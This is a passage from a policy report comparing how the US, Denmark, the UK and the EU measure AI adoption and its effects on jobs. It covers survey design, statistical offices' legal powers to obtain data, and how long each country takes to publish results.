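Developers also have a stake in the results, because they want customers to believe that AI is useful and the public to believe that it helps workers more than it replaces them. Classifying conversations gives them some room to favour that conclusion. For example, they must decide whether a user who asks for a finished report and then corrects one paragraph has automated the task. Outsiders usually can't repeat the analysis because the conversations are private, though this doesn't prove that any developer has slanted its figures. Developers also don't have to keep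 publishing. California's "observed" exposure score relies on Anthropic's usage data, so a change in Anthropic's methods could alter the state's unemployment figures for exposed workers.

### Should governments wait for better evidence?

A government might decide to wait when figures are this uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence. They recommend that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outside researchers who test AI systems have legal protection, and that harm be monitored after a system's release.

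In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is indispensable but warn that demanding too much of it before regulating favours inaction. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research partly to delay regulation. The available evidence can also be lopsided, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are much easier to measure than others.

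Both papers would make companies reveal more, and Casper and colleagues think a government's first regulatory aim should be to make AI's risks easier to identify and study. The papers differ mainly in emphasis. Casper and colleagues worry more that a high standard of proof will protect the industry. Neither paper is mainly about employment, but the dispute over young workers raises the same problem. A government that insisted on official figures by occupation before helping graduates would have to wait years for most states to collect them, while one that acted on the ADP study alone might spend money on retraining people whose jobs had disappeared because of interest rates.

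The standard of proof should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Adding an occupation field to payroll filings is worthwhile even if AI turns out to have little effect, because the data have other uses. A tax on companies that replace workers with AI would need much stronger evidence, since it could discourage useful investment and would be hard to apply fairly.

Governments can also use firms' expectations about AI adoption, as long as they check them later. A Federal Reserve (2026) note reports that in early 2025 around 9 percent of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and that adoption matched this figure at the end of June. The following winter, firms were also roughly right in expecting adoption to reach 22 percent within six months. It was 19.8 percent in early May and 24.6 percent by early October.

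Predictions about jobs are less certain. About nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Executives know more about their own hiring plans, but neither group's forecasts have been tested as firms' adoption plans have.

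## Do other countries' laws allow faster measurement?

The American dispute over young workers is partly about whether the firms that adopted AI are the ones hiring fewer beginners. US researchers have mostly had to infer this from exposure scores, but two economists could check it directly in Denmark because the state already held a monthly record of everyone's job.

### Denmark's registers

Denmark has kept a central population register since 1968 and gives every resident a personal number. The tax authorities compile records of every job, and Statistics Denmark, the national statistical office, turns them into an employment register. The register lists each worker's pay, hours, occupation and industry for every month since 2008.

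Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used the register both to select people for their survey and to look up their records. They drew random workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software developers, journalists, teachers and office clerks, and invited all the relevant workers there through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. In late 2023 and again in late 2024 they invited 115,000 people, and about 25,000 gave complete answers each time. They did not have to ask about past pay or hours, because a de-identified version of the personal number linked each respondent to their records from before and after ChatGPT came out.

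The 2024 answers showed that chatbot use depended heavily on the employer. Among workers whose employer did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 percent had used one at work, compared with 93 percent where the employer encouraged their use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training. But users' pay and hours had followed almost the same path as those of similar non-users, and the researchers could rule out average effects above 2 percent. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, had ruled out effects above 1 percent, as FlowingData (2025) reported.

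The register also showed that chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but there were too few of them to raise the average.

Employment of early-career workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. This is the most useful result for the American dispute because it counts against the idea that adopters were replacing their junior staff. AI could still have reduced employment if managers everywhere hired fewer graduates because they expected AI to improve. Both groups of workplaces would then have cut back together, and the comparison would have missed the effect. The records also stop in December 2024, before AI could do long tasks on its own.

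It is unclear when the researchers began planning, so only the last part of the process can be timed. The second survey ended in December 2024, and Marginal Revolution's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) discussed the results in April, about four months later. Those four months include the time taken to link the survey to pay records. The March 2026 version of the study still had data only through December 2024, although Statistics Denmark updates the employment data continuously.

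The main legal difference from the United States is that the tax authorities routinely send data to the statistical office, whereas the US tax code keeps such data from BLS. Researchers have narrower access. Statistics Denmark generally lets people at approved institutions analyse de-identified records on its own servers and take away results, but not the records. Researchers cannot lawfully use the records to find out whether a particular journalist uses ChatGPT.

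### The UK's fortnightly survey

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has stronger powers than most US agencies. Under the Statistics of Trade Act 1947, it can require businesses to answer a survey, and those that refuse can be fined. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, it can also require public authorities and larger companies to supply existing records it needs for its statistics. It can request data from central government departments but not require it, though it may report a refusal to Parliament.

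ONS's main AI figures come from a voluntary survey, the Business Insights and Conditions Survey. ONS set it up as a temporary measure in the first days of the March 2020 lockdown, according to Rabaiotti's *A voice for UK businesses* (2024), and kept it going, much as the Census Bureau turned its pandemic survey of small firms into BTOS. About 39,000 businesses receive the form. Staff review the questions twice a month and can add, change or drop them between rounds (ONS 2024). A 60-day public comment period would not fit that schedule. ONS publishes results four days after a round closes.

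The survey's first figures on AI show the risk of moving that fast. In June 2023, six and a half months after ChatGPT's release, ONS reported that 16 percent of businesses were using at least one of several AI applications. Most of this was spam filtering. Computer Weekly's *Latest ONS data shows that 10% of UK businesses plan to adopt* gives 11 percent for spam filters and 4 percent for chatbots. ONS introduced a different question that September, and the reported share of businesses using AI was about 10 percent. Because the question had changed, the two figures do not show that AI use fell over the summer.

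The September question has lasted much better. It lists specific technologies, such as text generation and image processing, and a business that ticks any of them counts as a user. *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (ONS, 2026) put adoption among all businesses at 25 percent on this measure in December 2025, and ONS put it at 29 percent in June 2026. BTOS began asking about AI in the same month as this British series, but has changed its wording twice since. The freedom to change questions quickly therefore let the UK start three months earlier, but with a poor question, and the UK got its better series by keeping the September wording unchanged.

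ONS used its freedom again when it added questions on how much firms use AI to the round that opened on 15 June 2026. It published an analysis on 20 July. Among firms with at least ten staff that use AI, only 10 percent reported using it extensively. Large firms were often unsure, which suggests that the person filling in the form didn't know what the rest of the company was doing.

The British answers on jobs also differ from the American ones. Among businesses using AI to improve their operations, 6 percent said it had reduced their headcount and 1 percent said it had increased it. In the latest BTOS supplement, the two answers were almost equally common. The British sample is much smaller and the question went out several months later, so the difference between the countries may not be real. But the British form has the clear advantage of letting businesses answer "not sure" or "not applicable",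 and about 30 percent of these businesses did so. The three published American answers add up to 100 percent, although many US managers presumably don't know either.

ONS has had serious trouble getting people to respond to its surveys. The Royal Statistical Society, a professional body, reported after a 2025 roundtable that response rates are falling worldwide and that the problem is "especially sharp in the UK". In October 2023, ONS had to suspend its usual estimates from the Labour Force Survey, the source of the unemployment rate, because so few households were answering. It later launched an improvement plan in response to critical reviews, as Allin recounts in *Getting the Full Picture*.

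The business survey's response rate has held up better. It was 19.7 percent in a round that ONS ran over the New Year of 2022 and 26.7 percent in June 2026, about twice the rate for BTOS. A 26.7 percent response is still only about 10,000 replies, too few for much local detail. The survey also leaves out finance and insurance, a sector that is among the heaviest users of AI in the US.

### The EU's yearly survey

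Most official AI figures for the European Union come from an annual survey of business technology. National statistical offices carry out the survey, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, combines the results. The European Commission sets the questions by regulation the year before. For the 2026 survey, it published a draft on 9 April 2025 and took comments until 7 May, according to Europalov's *Europeisk næringslivsstatistikk*, a Norwegian summary. A committee of member states approved the text in June, and the Commission adopted it on 3 July. The procedure took 85 days, close to the 91-day minimum for clearance in the US.

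The wait afterwards is much longer. The European Commission (2024) adopted the questions for the 2025 survey on 9 July 2024, and Eurostat released the AI results 520 days later, on 11 December 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). The BTOS supplement took slightly less time, even counting from when the Census Bureau first proposed its questions. If Eurostat releases its results on the same date in 2026, that year's figures will appear 611 days after the first draft.

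The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310* (2025) lists eight kinds of AI that every member state must ask firms about, from speech recognition to self-driving vehicles. Questions about what firms use AI for are optional, so some countries may not ask them. No compulsory question covers whether AI has changed the number of staff. A government that wanted to add such a question after July 2025 would have had to wait for the 2027 survey or run its own.

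In return, the EU gets figures that are comparable across 27 countries. The share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 7.7 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports a range from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42.0 percent in Denmark. Other surveys of Europe cause the same confusion as private figures do in the US. In October 2026, EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reported a rate more than twice Eurostat's. But that survey covered a different range of firms and also counted algorithmic management, in which software assigns or monitors work.

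### What EU law lets statisticians obtain

In late 2024 the EU gave statistical offices the power to ask private companies for data free of charge, a power no US statistical agency has. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3018* (2024), the data must be strictly necessary for European statistics. They must also be unavailable any other way, or reusing them must save businesses a considerable amount of form-filling. Small firms are mostly exempt.

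The company and the office then have three months to agree on terms. If they fail, the office can make a second request, which the company has to obey. If Eurostat makes the request, it can set a deadline as short as 15 days and fine a company that misses it. A request sent on 1 January 2027 could therefore become compulsory by mid-April. That is three and a half months, roughly the shortest time it takes to clear a new US survey.

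This could produce the customer lists that Goldschlag wants from AI companies and that S. 4476 would exclude. The regulation normally limits requests to non-personal data, which would include most names of companies that pay for a chatbot. A European developer might object that the data aren't strictly necessary because the annual survey already asks firms about AI. The office could answer that a list would let it shorten the survey.

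Enforcement may be weak. Eurostat's fines are capped at €25,000, or €50,000 for a repeat offence within three years, which is very little for a large AI developer. National governments set the penalties for failing to comply with requests from their own statistical offices. Heads of statistical offices met in Warsaw in April 2025 to discuss how to use the new power, according to Statistics Poland's *High-Level Meeting of Directors-General and Presidents of NSIs* (2025), but no published AI figure appears to depend on that power yet.

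The same regulation also requires public bodies to give their country's statistical office free, timely and detailed access to administrative data, and to consult that office when they design a new register or close an old one. A comparable US law would open the New Hires directory to the Census Bureau, and might have given statisticians a say before states built payroll systems without an occupation field. The Commission proposed the EU amendment in July 2023, as recorded in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), and it entered into force less than 18 months later, in December 2024. Congress, by contrast, has left the tax-data gap open since 2002.

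Europe's strict privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), makes exceptions for statistics. It normally stops an organisation from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, but it treats statistics as compatible. A statistical office can therefore study wage records that employers filed for tax, as long as it uses no more personal data than it needs and protects them, for example by replacing names with codes. It may not use them to support a decision about a particular person. National law can also limit some individual rights, such as the right to object, where they would seriously hinder the work. Unlike the GDPR, US law also limits which agencies may have tax and New Hires records.

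EU law on emergency data collection is stricter than the Paperwork Reduction Act. Eurostat can start an urgent collection only after the EU has activated one of its formal crisis mechanisms, which a slow loss of office jobs would almost certainly not trigger. Even then, countries can decline to take part.

### What the comparison can show

The table gives the times that can be established for comparable stages.

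| Survey | From proposed or settled questions to first results | From first questionnaires to first results |
|---|---|---|
| US: BTOS AI supplement, 2025–26 | 503 days from the first notice | 171 days |
| EU: technology survey, 2025 | 520 days from the adopted questions | Differs by country |
| UK: questions on extent of AI use, June 2026 | Unclear when ONS proposed them | 35 days |
| Denmark: second chatbot survey, late 2024 | Unclear when planning began | About five months, including the link to pay and hours |

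At the British pace, the Census Bureau would have published the results of its supplement 136 days sooner. That would have required a tradeoff, because the Bureau spent 12 weeks surveying a sample of 1.2 million firms, while ONS sent its form to 39,000 over two weeks. Publishing a quick national figure from one panel first, and the detailed results later, would not have required a change in the law.

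The effect of adopting another country's rules in the US is much harder to predict. Denmark has about six million people and one national tax authority, while the US would have to combine wage records from every state. Danes may also trust their government more, but only about 22 percent of the workers invited to the chatbot survey completed it. The register let the researchers check whether those who answered had similar ages, earnings and wealth to everyone else. Two University of Chicago centres helped pay for the study, so it doesn't show that Statistics Denmark could afford to repeat the survey every year.

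A new law also can't create records that were never collected. Humlum and Vestergaard could compare workers before and after ChatGPT because Denmark had been recording occupations and hours for more than a decade. Even if Congress copied the Danish rules on access next year, wage records in most states would still not show what job anyone did in 2022, though the occupations on old tax returns could fill part of that gap.
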